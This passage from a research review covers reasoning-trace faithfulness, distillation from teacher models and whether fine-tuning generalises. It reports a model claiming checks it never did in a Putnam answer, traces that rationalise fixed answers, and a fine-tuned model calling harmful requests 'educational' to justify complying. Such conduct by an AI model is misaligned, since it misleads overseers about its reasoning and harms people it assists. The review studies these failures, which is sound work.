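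The researchers found another kind of failure in answers to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. One problem asks for which positive integers $n$ the equation $2a^n+3b^n=4c^n$ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, found that $n=1$ works and tried one set of numbers for $n=2$. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every larger $n$, but it never did that examination. Because the final answer is right, a reward for matching the answer key would reinforce this response as strongly as one with a valid proof. Even so, in all three pairs of models the researchers compared, the one trained with such rewards to reason at length took fewer of these shortcuts.

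Asking opposite questions works well for facts about rivers and release dates because one answer must be yes and the other no. But in ethics, a model could argue for seeing Mr Ahmed's son first in one conversation and for asking Mr Ahmed first in another, and both arguments might be sound. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that their method is harder to apply where several answers are defensible. An experimenter could still look for a principle that the model relies on in one case and drops in another without giving a reason.

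### When the model has already settled on an answer

A reasoning trace may have less influence when the model strongly favours an answer from the start. Wan, Jia and Li (2025) tested this in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They first had each model answer multiple-choice questions directly, and treated nearly all the probability falling on one option as a strong prior belief. They then had the model write a trace and answer again.

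Their most detailed analysis was of Mistral-7B on commonsense questions. When the model's prior belief was strong, it usually kept its first answer, whether right or wrong. Its traces were also shorter, focused on explaining the favoured option, and gave fewer reasons against the others. When the belief was weak, the final answer depended more on the quality of the trace. Traces helped most in algebra, raising accuracy from 21.7 to 34.3 per cent for Mistral-7B and from 24.4 to 52.8 per cent for OLMo2-7B. On commonsense questions, Mistral-7B did slightly worse with a trace, scoring 69.0 per cent compared with 71.1 per cent without one.

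These are correlations in small models, and a sensible reasoner would produce some of the same pattern. Someone sure that the answer is a grocery cart doesn't need to discuss fruit baskets at length. The evidence against the model comes from cases where it was confident but wrong and didn't correct itself in the trace.

The finding matters for exam training because training on answer keys makes particular answers more probable. A model that had learned thousands of official conclusions might strongly favour "disorderly participation" as soon as it read about villagers blocking a road. Its reasoning trace could then mention the ignored complaints and the cheap land sale without either affecting the verdict. Wan and colleagues didn't train any models, so this remains a prediction.

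### Whether training changes faithfulness

In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) compared models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The models tracked four letters in four boxes through a series of swaps, writing down the full arrangement after each one. Xin replaced one of these arrangements with a wrong one and let the model continue. If the final answer followed from the wrong arrangement, the model was relying on the written arrangements.

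Xin found that post-training had almost no effect on how often the answers of Alibaba's larger Qwen3 models followed an altered step, counting only problems where the model's own working had been correct up to that step.

| Parameters | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 58% | 86% |
| 4 billion | 93% | 91% |
| 8 billion | 93% | 94% |
| 14 billion | 97% | 100% |

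The jump in the 1.7-billion-parameter model came with a large improvement at the task itself, so Xin attributes the jump to ability. This is a clean version of the third test because every correct step is known, but the task almost forces a model to pass, since without written steps none of the models that could do the task beat chance once there were four or more swaps. A model can rank the four actions in Mr Ahmed's case without writing anything, so its trace there, unlike a list of box positions, could have no effect on its answer. In the swap task, the models also had no prior bias about where the letters should end up.

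Other evidence suggests that training does affect whether a model acknowledges what influenced its answer. Xin cites a 2026 study by Young of twelve openly available reasoning models, in which training method and model family predicted whether a model acknowledged a hint better than model size did. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a fine-tuning method that cut undetected unfaithfulness from 88 to 6 per cent. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) changed reinforcement learning so that information about the answer had to pass through the reasoning trace. This improved their measures of faithfulness and made shortcuts easier to spot in the text in arithmetic with hints, code repair and mathematics. Unlike an exam key, these last two methods target faithfulness directly.

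*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes training that had the opposite effect, though it uses "faithful" to mean sticking to a source text. It links alignment training, which teaches a model approved behaviour, to models overriding a source that conflicts with what they have learned. In such cases, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct stayed faithful to the source 69.6 per cent of the time when it answered directly and 54.3 per cent when it reasoned first. For this model, writing out the reasoning strengthened the trained position. If training on official conclusions from an exam key has the same effect, longer traces would not make a model more open to the facts of a case.

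None of these studies trained a model on explanations written from an answer key and then altered its reasons to see whether the answer changed. Lee and colleagues' experiment comes closest. When solving new problems without seeing any answer, the student model trained on reverse traces stated its final answer within the first fifth of its reasoning in 48.7 per cent of cases, compared with 36.5 per cent for the one trained on forward traces. The rest of the reasoning may then have little effect on the answer. But an early answer can also be a guess that the model goes on to check, and Lee and colleagues did not edit the traces to find out which it was.

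## Which features of a demonstration the model copies

If a student model states its answer early because the answer came early in its training traces, it has copied a habit along with the mathematics. To find out which habits matter, experimenters keep the questions the same, change the demonstrations and compare the resulting models.

### Wrong numbers and shuffled steps

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a student model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on 4,618 mathematics traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba. All the traces ended in the right answer. Training on the intact traces raised the student's average score on four mathematics tests from 54.2 to 66.3 per cent.

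Errors inside the steps did little harm. The student still scored 63.1 after training on an equal number of traces that ended in wrong answers. It scored 63.0 when the researchers removed all the reasoning keywords, such as "wait", and 62.0 when they replaced 70 per cent of the digits with random ones, which can produce statements like 1 + 1 = 3. When the researchers randomised every digit, the score fell to 2.7.

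The researchers then changed the sequence of steps without editing the text within them. They had another model split each trace into steps at each backtrack, self-check or other change of direction. The table gives the student model's average score after the researchers shuffled, deleted or replaced some of these steps.

| Change to the traces | A third of steps | Two-thirds | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|
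| Shuffled | 62.3 | 57.2 | 56.1 |
| Deleted | 62.3 | 53.5 | 49.5 |
| Replaced with steps from other problems | 63.7 | 52.0 | 44.5 |

Disturbing a third of the steps did about as much damage as randomising most of the digits, so the contrast between order and content appears only when a larger share is changed. Small differences in these averages also mean little, since one of the four tests has only 30 problems and removing a fifth of the keywords gave a lower score (62.3) than removing all of them. The drops of 10 points or more are much too large to be chance variation.

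Li, Cao and colleagues sum up their result as "structure, not content". By structure they mean the logical order of the steps, in which a check follows the thing it checks and a second attempt follows a failed first one, not the layout of the answer. Every altered trace kept the same markers around the reasoning and the same final write-up. The student model trained on shuffled steps therefore saw the correct layout, but it gained almost nothing from the training. This is evidence against the idea that models learn only a format.

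That student did copy the surface features of its demonstrations. Over 92 per cent of its responses opened with a phrase such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", when there was nothing yet to reconsider. Students trained on steps from other problems would write "Case 2" without a "Case 1".

The result for deleting every step matters for exam material. It left only the final write-up, which explains the solution at length but contains none of the search for it. Students trained on these write-ups did worse than the untrained model. The researchers also tried the short worked solutions that come with NuminaMath, and the average fell to 43.8. They print one short answer of this kind, to a problem that asks for how many integers $n$ the expression

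$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(n^2)-(\log n)^2}{\log n-3}}$$

is a real number. The answer assumes at the outset that the denominator must be positive, so that $n$ is above 1,000. It later derives that $n$ is at most 100, notices the contradiction, drops the first condition and concludes that there are 100 such integers. There are 901. A trace that went back to question the opening assumption would have shown a student something useful at that point. But the short solutions also differ from the long traces in length and authorship, so the missing search may not be the only reason they did harm.

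### Copying the teacher's hesitations

In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained the base version of Qwen2.5-32B on only 920 reasoning traces, one for each AIME problem from 1983 to 2023. DeepSeek-R1 generated the traces, and the researchers kept all of them, including the roughly 15 per cent that ended in a wrong answer. Training raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 16.8 to 61.2 per cent.

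The student's style changed too. The base model worked through problems in formal steps, while the student wrote "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively" about as freely as R1 does. When the researchers blocked the student from producing these words, its performance dropped but stayed comparable, and it found other ways to change approach or question its earlier work. The keyword result showed that a student can also learn this behaviour from traces without the words. Together, these results suggest that the hesitation words are mostly a sign of the useful behaviour.

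### When the steps are false

Random digits leave most of a trace's argument intact, but Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) made the argument wrong in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*. One of their questions lists Morus Hasratyan's jobs and asks who else employed him while he was at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. A correct trace contains the right question type, which is something happening during another event, and the relevant fact that he worked at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. An incorrect trace contains the wrong question type and an irrelevant job, but both traces end with the right answer.

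The table gives the percentage of correct final answers for two small students on three collections of questions.

| Questions | Student | No traces | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp (overlapping events) | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| MARCO (web searches) | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
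| bAbI (simple stories) | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Bhambri and colleagues conclude that correct traces don't reliably produce correct answers, and their mixed results support this. But they also treat the two as independent, which their results don't establish. Their statistical test found no link between correct traces and correct answers in students trained on incorrect traces, but that doesn't prove there is none. Training on incorrect traces may also have had only a weak effect on the traces the students wrote, since on the overlapping-events questions, the students trained on irrelevant facts still quoted the right fact 57 and 74 per cent of the time.

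In four of the six rows, students did better with no traces than with correct ones, which suggests that they could find the answer in the passage without writing a trace first. A false trace can do little harm if the answer doesn't depend on it. In the one row where traces made a large difference, correct traces helped more than false ones. A larger student, Llama-3.1-8B, also did slightly better on the overlapping-events questions with correct traces (82.0 against 79.3).

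The same researchers asked 100 people to rate different kinds of trace for the overlapping-events questions. They found the short correct traces much easier to understand than R1's rambling ones, but training on R1's traces gave the highest accuracy in all but one of the models tested. Explanations written to help candidates follow the reasoning, such as NHS England's rationales, may therefore be poor examples for a model to learn from.

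### Learning to leave the reasoning out

A developer who trains on answer keys may have no reasoning traces to include. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, researchers fine-tuned four small reasoning models on chemistry questions. Each example response explained the answer and then stated it, with no separate reasoning trace before the explanation.

Two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, stopped writing any usable traces for chemistry questions. Their chemistry accuracy still rose, to between 50 and 57 per cent, so checking only the answers would not have revealed the missing traces. The models could still have reasoned in the explanation, which comes before the answer but did not count as a trace in the study.

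The habit spread to other subjects. After the chemistry training, Qwen3-8B wrote a usable trace for only 60 per cent of school mathematics problems. It answered 98 per cent of those problems correctly and 80 per cent overall, which implies that it was right only about half the time without a usable trace. It may have written usable traces mainly for the easier problems, so the gap doesn't measure how much a trace helps.

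Small layout details had large effects. Developers can represent a missing trace by omitting the markers that normally surround it, or by including the markers with nothing between them. For a Llama model trained to reason on R1's traces, omitting the markers left no usable traces in chemistry, while empty markers preserved 71 per cent of them. Qwen3-8B, however, kept its mathematics traces better without the markers.

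When a demonstration contains an empty reasoning trace, supervised fine-tuning rewards the model for leaving its own trace empty. The researchers could prevent much of the resulting loss in performance by excluding the empty part from the training score. This worked less well for Olmo-3-7B, which tended to leave its traces unfinished. Training Olmo on new traces from a stronger teacher made it leave even more unfinished, and it completed only 22 per cent of its traces on the mathematics problems.

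This experiment is the clearest example among the demonstration experiments of a model copying layout. It also shows that layout and ability are separable, since the models could stop producing the trace and still learn the chemistry.

### Long answers to easy questions

Good reasoners spend more effort on harder questions. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether student models learn this from their teacher model in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* The title begins with a Chinese idiom about someone who tries to copy how people walk in the city of Handan, fails, and forgets how to walk normally.

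The researchers gave arithmetic, logic and everyday reasoning questions to R1 and the six smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning traces. They compared the length of each trace with the time people took to answer the same question. The average correlation was 0.64 for R1 and 0.34 for the smaller models, which had scored 0.53 before they were trained on R1's traces. The training therefore seems to have weakened a correlation that the smaller models already had.

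Students can learn that a hard competition needs more work than an easy one, though they may still misjudge which of two short logic puzzles is harder. In the experiment by Li, Cao and colleagues, the student's responses averaged about 4,000 tokens on an ordinary set of competition problems and 16,000 on the harder AIME, while the untrained model's response length barely changed. Hu, Peng and colleagues propose that students simply multiply the length of their old answers by about 2.44, whatever the difficulty. That claim is too strong, because the figure comes from comparing average length per correct answer, which cannot show whether a student treats easy and hard questions differently.

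The student models were no less accurate even though they lost the human pattern of effort. They averaged 90.0 per cent on these questions, compared with 85.7 for the models they started from. The loss matters more for how we interpret a trace. If a model would write three pages about Mr Ahmed whether or not his wishes were in doubt, the length of its answer is no evidence that the case was difficult for it.

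### Two teachers with the same problems

The choice of teacher can matter even when every trace ends in the right answer. Li, Xi and colleagues (*On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, 2026) collected traces for about 500,000 mathematics problems from an updated version of R1 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. They kept only correct traces and trained each student on one teacher's set. The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests.

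| Student | Taught by R1 | Taught by gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 29.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 62.7% |

R1's students did worse even though they predicted their training text better. Their average prediction error settled at 0.2 to 0.3, compared with about 0.6 for gpt-oss's students. R1's traces contain more routine text, such as simple arithmetic, which is easy to predict and lowers the average. The two groups' errors were much closer on words that redirect or advance the argument. Low training error is therefore a poor guide to what a student has learned, and the same would apply to exam explanations full of stock phrases.

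Another model labelled the steps in each set of traces. In R1's traces, 33.3 per cent of steps proposed a new approach and 62.0 per cent continued an existing one, compared with 22.5 and 74.6 per cent for gpt-oss. R1 was also more likely to propose a second approach before working out the first. Its student models learned to do the same, and sometimes proposed an idea again after it had failed. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) describes an extreme form in which small student models repeat themselves or reflect for so long that they never give an answer.

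Li, Xi and colleagues tested whether the branching itself did harm by sorting R1's traces by how many of their steps contained words such as "perhaps" or "alternatively". Qwen3-8B averaged 59.6 per cent when trained only on the half with the fewest such steps, and 56.2 per cent when trained on the half with the most. Removing the longest fifth of the traces lowered the score to 54.5 per cent, so the gain didn't come from cutting long traces. More training and a higher limit on output length did not close the gap between the teachers.

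Branching explains only part of that gap. The best filter recovered 2.2 of the 5.3 points that separated Qwen3-8B's two versions, and the two teachers differ in many other ways. Sorting traces by keywords is also a crude way to find branching. But the sorted traces all came from one teacher, so the filtering result is better evidence about branching than the comparison between teachers.

### Direct reasoning that helps and direct reasoning that harms

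These results seem to contradict the work on reverse traces. Peng and colleagues criticized those traces for teaching a linear and confident style, but gpt-oss reasons more directly than R1, and models trained on its traces perform better than models trained on R1's.

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 write reasoning traces for mathematics problems, with and without a full solution in view. They then trained it on 800 correct traces of one kind or the other. In a related comparison on 100 problems, providing the solution cut hesitation words from 182.5 to 8.8 per response.

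| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 92.2% |
| Traces written without the solution | 51.0% | 90.9% |
| Traces written with the solution in view | 20.2% | 65.5% |

One explanation is that direct reasoning is a good example only if its writer found it without the answer. When gpt-oss goes straight to a solution, something in the problem has led it there, and a student model can learn to respond to the same thing. A writer who already has the solution can be just as direct because of that knowledge, which the student won't have.

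Lee and colleagues ran the best test of this, because the same model wrote both sets of traces and length did not explain why the student trained on the reverse traces did much worse. Kim and colleagues did not control for length, and their guided traces were about a sixth as long as the others. Lee and colleagues found the same effect in programming. Every program in the training data had passed its checks, but reverse traces still lowered the share of tasks solved on one test from 68.3 to 58.8 per cent.

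Their student also behaved as if it had never learned to search. Its training traces were shorter than the forward ones, but its responses to new problems were about 29 per cent longer. It reached no answer on 7.4 per cent of problems, compared with 0.4 per cent for the student trained on forward traces.

However, seeing the answer doesn't by itself spoil a trace, as Lee and colleagues showed with their neutral instructions. The harm depends on how the writer uses the answer. When Kim and colleagues showed their model only the final write-up of a solution, without the long reasoning behind it, the model wrote nearly as much as it did with no help and hesitated nearly as often. On chat requests, the outline method of Peng and colleagues beat forward traces, though its writer could see the answer throughout.

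Part of the conflict is also about what counts as "direct". The traces from gpt-oss are direct only by comparison with R1's. More than a fifth of their steps still propose a new approach, and "Check", "Actually" and "Wait" are among their characteristic words. The guided traces in the experiment by Kim and colleagues had almost no hesitation. Perhaps student models need a moderate amount of exploration, and R1 supplies too much while a writer who has the solution supplies too little.

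A lack of exploration can't explain the whole loss. Lee and colleagues deleted the line that gave the answer away early, which added no exploration, and the student still recovered most of what it had lost.

A better account is that each step should follow from the question and the earlier steps, which are all the student will have when it works alone. An answer that appears at the start follows from neither, and shuffling the steps destroys the connection between them. A genuine attempt that ends in a wrong answer mostly preserves that connection, which would explain why training on wrong answers lowered the score of Li, Cao and colleagues' student by only about 3 points. The account also fits a test by Li, Xi and colleagues, who deleted a random tenth of the steps from each trace. The deletions hurt students trained on gpt-oss's traces more than those trained on R1's, as expected if the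 steps in gpt-oss's traces depend more closely on one another.

The random digits are harder to explain this way, because a random number doesn't follow from anything before it. The student model may have learned the sequence of operations and ignored the numbers, but nobody has shown this. None of these studies separately varied how direct the traces were and whether the model writing them had seen the answer. Researchers could do this by having gpt-oss and R1 each write traces with and without the answer, then comparing sets with the same amount of branching.

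Kim and colleagues also studied training in which a copy of the model that can see the solution guides the model's own attempts. This shortened responses in both chemistry and mathematics, but it quickly raised scores in chemistry and made the mathematics responses worse. They attribute the difference to the range of tasks, since a confident style works well on familiar kinds of problem and fails on new ones. A model trained on a few recurring types of exam question could therefore seem unharmed until it meets a different type.

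Most of these experiments used questions with a single right answer, where an abandoned approach is often wasted effort. In ethics, an alternative that the writer rejects may be an essential part of the answer. A developer who used the keyword filter to discard traces full of "perhaps" and "alternatively" might lose the ones that consider asking Mr Ahmed before speaking to his son.

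## Whether the training carries over to other tasks

Most of the experiments on reasoning traces trained and tested models on mathematics, so the gains could come from habits that work only on competition problems. To pass the second test of judgment, a model has to improve at tasks that were not in its training data. Researchers have disagreed since early 2025 about which kind of training achieves this.

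### A claim that began with a card game

In early 2025, Chu and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) in a paper titled *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. One of their tasks was a game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Fine-tuned models played well under the training rule but often failed under the new one. Models that were trained with RL after fine-tuning did better under the new rule, and tasks with images gave a similar result.

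With a jack, a 2, a 3 and a 4, a player can make 24 as 10 + 2 + 3 × 4 if the jack counts as 10. If the prompt sets the jack at 5, the player needs a different expression, such as (5 − 2 + 3) × 4. A model that has memorised the training rule will keep giving the first expression, which is the same mistake as still answering ADCB after reading that Mr Ahmed and his son no longer speak.

Later in 2025, Huan and colleagues tested the claim in a setting closer to what developers do. They trained models on mathematics, using either reinforcement learning or fine-tuning, and tested them on other subjects. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) summarises the study as finding that reinforcement learning also helped with other tasks, whether or not they needed much reasoning, while fine-tuning often made models worse at tasks that needed little reasoning.

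If the claim held in general, developers could expect little carryover to other tasks from training a model to copy worked solutions, and more from rewarding it for matching the answer key. Later experiments suggest that much of the difference came from the training data and the length of training.

### Instructions that never changed

Lin and colleagues reran the card game and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They first reproduced the failure. When they changed the instructions, for example by asking for the numbers 1 to 4 instead of "up", "down", "left" and "right", the fine-tuned models' success usually rose briefly during training and then fell to almost zero.

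The researchers suspected that the models were ignoring the instructions. Every training example had used the same ones, so a model could use only what varied, which was the cards or the position of the boxes. To check, the researchers gave the models new instructions but marked the answers by the old rules. In Sokoban, the models scored almost as well as on the ordinary test, so they were still playing by the rules from training.

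Lin and colleagues fixed this by varying the instructions. Each Sokoban example used four random words for the directions and explained what they meant. Models trained this way did much better with unfamiliar instructions and lost little on the original task. Varied instructions weren't enough for harder puzzles. Models trained on answers alone did much worse on larger grids or with five cards, and reasoning traces helped. Fine-tuning with both varied instructions and traces matched or beat reinforcement learning on these two games. But the traces came from a model that had already had reinforcement learning on the same game, so the result doesn't show that fine-tuning could have done as well without any reinforcement learning.

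Politics exams have a fixed element of the same kind. If every training question assumes that lawful channels work, the training doesn't teach a model to check whether they do. The model might then advise the villagers to complain to the township office even after they say it has ignored three complaints. Adding more questions from the same exam wouldn't help, since they would share the assumption. The training data would need cases where the channels had failed and the right answer was different.

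### Five starting points for one model

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of training data on the same models. They used base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained as assistants, and fine-tuned each copy on about 20,000 examples of one kind of data.

Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the same family as most of the students, wrote the main set of examples. Each example had a long reasoning trace for a mathematics problem, followed by a tidy step-by-step write-up. The researchers kept only responses with correct final answers. They made a second set by deleting the traces. A third set paired the same problems with the solutions in NuminaMath, which takes about a third of its problems from Chinese school exams. The last set had long traces for Countdown, a game of combining given numbers with simple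 arithmetic to reach a target.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Qwen3-14B. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 44.1 | 37.5 |
| Long traces with write-ups | 66.0 | 63.3 | 55.1 |
| The same write-ups without the traces | 17.0 | 48.3 | 40.3 |
| NuminaMath solutions | 14.0 | 38.4 | 20.4 |
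| Long traces from Countdown | 41.7 | 53.0 | 43.8 |

Training on mathematics traces raised the science score by 19 points and the programming score by almost 18. When Ren and colleagues trained the model on traces for programming problems, its score on AIME, a mathematics exam, also rose, to 60.3.

Learning an answer format can explain only a small part of these gains. The write-ups taught the model how to lay out a solution and where to put the final answer, but training on them without the traces added only about two to four points on each test. However, models trained on the write-ups alone were better than those trained with the traces at following precise instructions (71.7 per cent against 68.9) and got higher marks for open-ended replies.

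The write-ups did less harm here than in the earlier experiment by Li, Cao and colleagues, whose student model got worse when it trained on write-ups alone. That student had already been trained as an assistant. The student here was a base model, which still has to learn to answer questions, so even a plain write-up can teach it something.

### Why the published solutions did harm

The NuminaMath row is the closest test so far of worked solutions against derived reasoning, because both used the same problems. Training on the worked solutions made the model no better at competition mathematics and worse at science and programming. Ren and colleagues say that people wrote these solutions, which are typically short, vary in quality and sometimes omit steps.

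The NuminaMath solutions differed from the long traces in other ways too. A model wrote the traces, which were much longer, and a program checked their answers. The paper mentions no such check for the NuminaMath solutions. The comparison therefore can't show that the lack of derived reasoning caused the harm.

Comparing the NuminaMath solutions with the write-ups is more informative. Qwen3-32B wrote each write-up after it had finished thinking, so the write-up, like a published solution, presents a result the writer already had. Both are therefore reverse by the definition used for traces. Yet students trained on the write-ups scored 10 points higher in science and 20 points higher in programming than students trained on the NuminaMath solutions. A solution is therefore not a bad training example just because it was written after the problem was solved.

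Ren and colleagues attribute the gap to quality, which is plausible. The NuminaMath solution mentioned earlier, which gave 100 integers instead of 901, would have failed an answer check. But the write-ups also came from a model related to the student model, and a model may learn more easily from text that resembles its own. A developer could tell these explanations apart by discarding the NuminaMath solutions with wrong answers, or by having Qwen3-32B rewrite the correct ones with every step filled in.

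Part of the loss in programming may also have come from the model failing to stop writing. After training on NuminaMath, the smaller Qwen3-8B fell from 29.1 to 7.9 per cent on LiveCodeBench. Its answers had shrunk to about 560 tokens on ordinary competition mathematics but averaged 13,800 on programming problems. A model that has learned to imitate short solutions shouldn't need that much text for a program, so many of the responses probably ran on without finishing. If so, the score understates how well the model could still program.

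### What a number game can teach

Countdown traces show a player trying a combination, finding that it misses the target, and going back to try another. They contain no science or programming. Training on them nearly tripled Qwen3-14B's AIME score, which is strong evidence that a model can apply a way of working learned on one kind of problem to another.

The evidence from science is weaker. On GPQA-Diamond, training on the game led to a score 4.7 points higher than training on the write-ups, but the test has only 198 questions, so chance could account for some of the gap. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam that depends more on knowledge, training on the write-ups led to the higher score, 69.1 per cent against 65.4.

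The game also helped some models much more than others. InternLM2.5-20B, which has more parameters than Qwen3-14B but started out weaker at mathematics, improved only from 53.7 to 54.5 per cent on MATH-500. Ren and colleagues infer that a model must already know a good deal to benefit from habits such as backtracking. On that reading, the game mostly helped Qwen3-14B use what it already knew. A model that learned careful reasoning from exam questions in one subject would likewise need some knowledge of another subject for that reasoning to help there.

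### Stopping before the recovery

The same study may explain some of the earlier failures. The table shows Qwen3-14B's scores as it trained on the long mathematics traces. Each update adjusts the model's parameters once, and 80 updates take it through all the examples once. IFEval measures whether a model follows precise instructions. The paper gives two GPQA-Diamond scores for the untrained model, 41.8 and 44.1, and the table uses 41.8.

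| Test | Before training | 20 updates | 80 updates | 640 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 77.8% | 68.2% | 91.3% | 95.1% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 41.8% | 28.3% | 49.0% | 63.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5% | 14.8% | 43.3% | 55.1% |
| IFEval | 64.2% | 36.1% | 59.6% | 68.9% |
| Tokens per MATH-500 response | 1,100 | 22,900 | 6,300 | 5,300 |

The model began writing long answers before it learned to use the extra space well. After 40 updates, it tried to solve a geometry problem by deriving an unmanageable fourth-degree equation. Its output included several remarks that it was stuck, but it never switched to a simpler approach and ran out of space. After 640 updates, it made an arithmetic slip on the same problem, but it then worked out the answer by another method, detected that the two results disagreed, and went back to correct the error.

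To reproduce the finding of Huan and colleagues, Ren and colleagues also ran a training schedule that ended after a single pass. AIME rose to 44.3 per cent, GPQA-Diamond reached only 44.6 and IFEval fell to 54.3. From these scores alone, one would conclude that the model had learned mathematics and little else. Ren and colleagues repeated the full training with three random seeds and saw the same dip and recovery each time.

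Repetition helped, which counts against the idea that fine-tuning fails because models memorise the examples. With the number and size of the updates held equal, training on 2,500 examples eight times led to an AIME score of 61.7 per cent, compared with 48.0 for training on 20,000 examples once. Repetition caused broad damage only under an aggressive schedule. Sixteen passes at a high, constant learning rate lowered the AIME score from a peak of 56.7 per cent to 37.0, and programming performance also fell.

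This makes short fine-tuning experiments hard to interpret. If a model does badly on unfamiliar ethics cases after one pass through an exam collection, the training may have taught it only templates, or the training may have stopped during the dip. Testing the model at several points in training would help distinguish these explanations.

### Models that copied the length

Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest of the four Qwen3 models in the study, never recovered on most of the tests. After the full training on long traces, its MATH-500 score had fallen slightly, from 58.9 to 56.2 per cent, and its average response had grown from 1,700 tokens to 16,800. On one number problem it found the right candidates early, then wrote "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it reached the length limit.

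Ren and colleagues compared how well Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-14B predicted 11 of the long training responses. The larger model gave a higher probability to 89 per cent of the tokens. The difference was largest at words such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait", which mark a conclusion or a change of course. The smaller model had learned to do the local calculations fairly well, but was much worse at predicting when a good solver would stop and reconsider.

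This model's MMLU-Pro score rose from 22.0 to 33.7 per cent, so the paper overstates the failure when it says that the gains were marginal or negative on every test. On GPQA-Diamond, however, the score fell from 14.3 to 9.4 per cent, where guessing among the four options would give 25. Responses averaged 28,200 tokens with a limit of about 32,800, so many must have hit the limit before reaching an answer. After training on the short write-ups, the same model scored 27.1 per cent. A developer with a small model might therefore do better to train it on plain explanations, although 27.1 is barely above guessing.

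### A habit of getting to an answer

The training examples were all mathematics, but Ren and colleagues also gave the models 300 harmful requests and counted how often they complied in full. For Qwen3-14B, the rate was 20.0 per cent before training, 23.3 after training on the write-ups and 53.7 after training on the same write-ups with the long traces.

The untrained model often refused in a line or two. After training on the traces, it would start with a warning, describe the request in its reasoning as being for "educational purposes", and then supply what was asked for. Every problem in the training data had an answer, and the right thing to do was to find it. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to look for ways round obstacles, and now treated its own tendency to refuse as one.

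That explanation remains a hypothesis. An automated search found phrases of self-justification in 6.3 per cent of the untrained model's responses, 31.0 per cent after training on the write-ups and 67.3 per cent after training on the traces. But longer responses have more room for such phrases, and training on the write-ups made them about five times as common while hardly changing how often the model complied. Still, the write-ups and the traces gave the same answers to the same problems, so something else about the traces must account for most of the difference in compliance.

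The result matters for judgment because it shows a reasoning habit carrying over to cases where it does harm. A doctor asked to keep a diagnosis from a patient may need to decline, and a model that has learned mainly to reach the requested answer may get worse at recognising when to decline.

### Giving fine-tuning as many attempts

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, pointed out that earlier comparisons had given reinforcement learning and fine-tuning very different amounts of material. A model trained with reinforcement learning made eight attempts at each problem, while a fine-tuned model usually saw one attempt.

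Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other reasoning tests covering science, healthcare, planning and everyday knowledge. Its average score was 33.8 before this training and 43.8 after reinforcement learning. They also fine-tuned versions of the model to copy attempts written by Qwen3-14B, by the reinforcement-trained Qwen2.5-7B, or by both.

| Source of the copied attempts | One correct attempt per problem | As many attempts as reinforcement learning |
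|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| The reinforcement-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% reinforcement-trained model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |

With equal numbers of attempts, fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning. Its 0.6-point lead could be noise, because each average has a standard error of about 0.4 and the researchers trained each version only once. On a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 and reinforcement learning scored 42.5.

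Hou and colleagues have shown that a student model can acquire general skills by copying, but in their experiment, matching reinforcement learning also depended on having a reinforcement-trained model to copy. A student trained on attempts from Qwen3-14B alone, a larger outside teacher, finished seven points behind reinforcement learning even when it saw the full number of attempts.

About 98,600 of the 138,000 copied attempts ended in a wrong answer, but including them still helped. Two other models rated most of the steps in these attempts as sound. Replacing about 10,000 of the wrong attempts with correct ones hardly changed the average (43.4 against 43.7). This agrees with the earlier finding that traces with wrong answers make nearly as good examples as correct ones.

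In another comparison using roughly equal compute, training on fewer attempts several times worked less well than training on all of them once. This seems to contradict Ren and colleagues' finding that repetition helps. The results differ possibly because Ren and colleagues' student models were copying long traces from a much larger model, which take several passes to learn, whereas Hou and colleagues got their best results from text close to the student model's own.

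### A gap that was partly format

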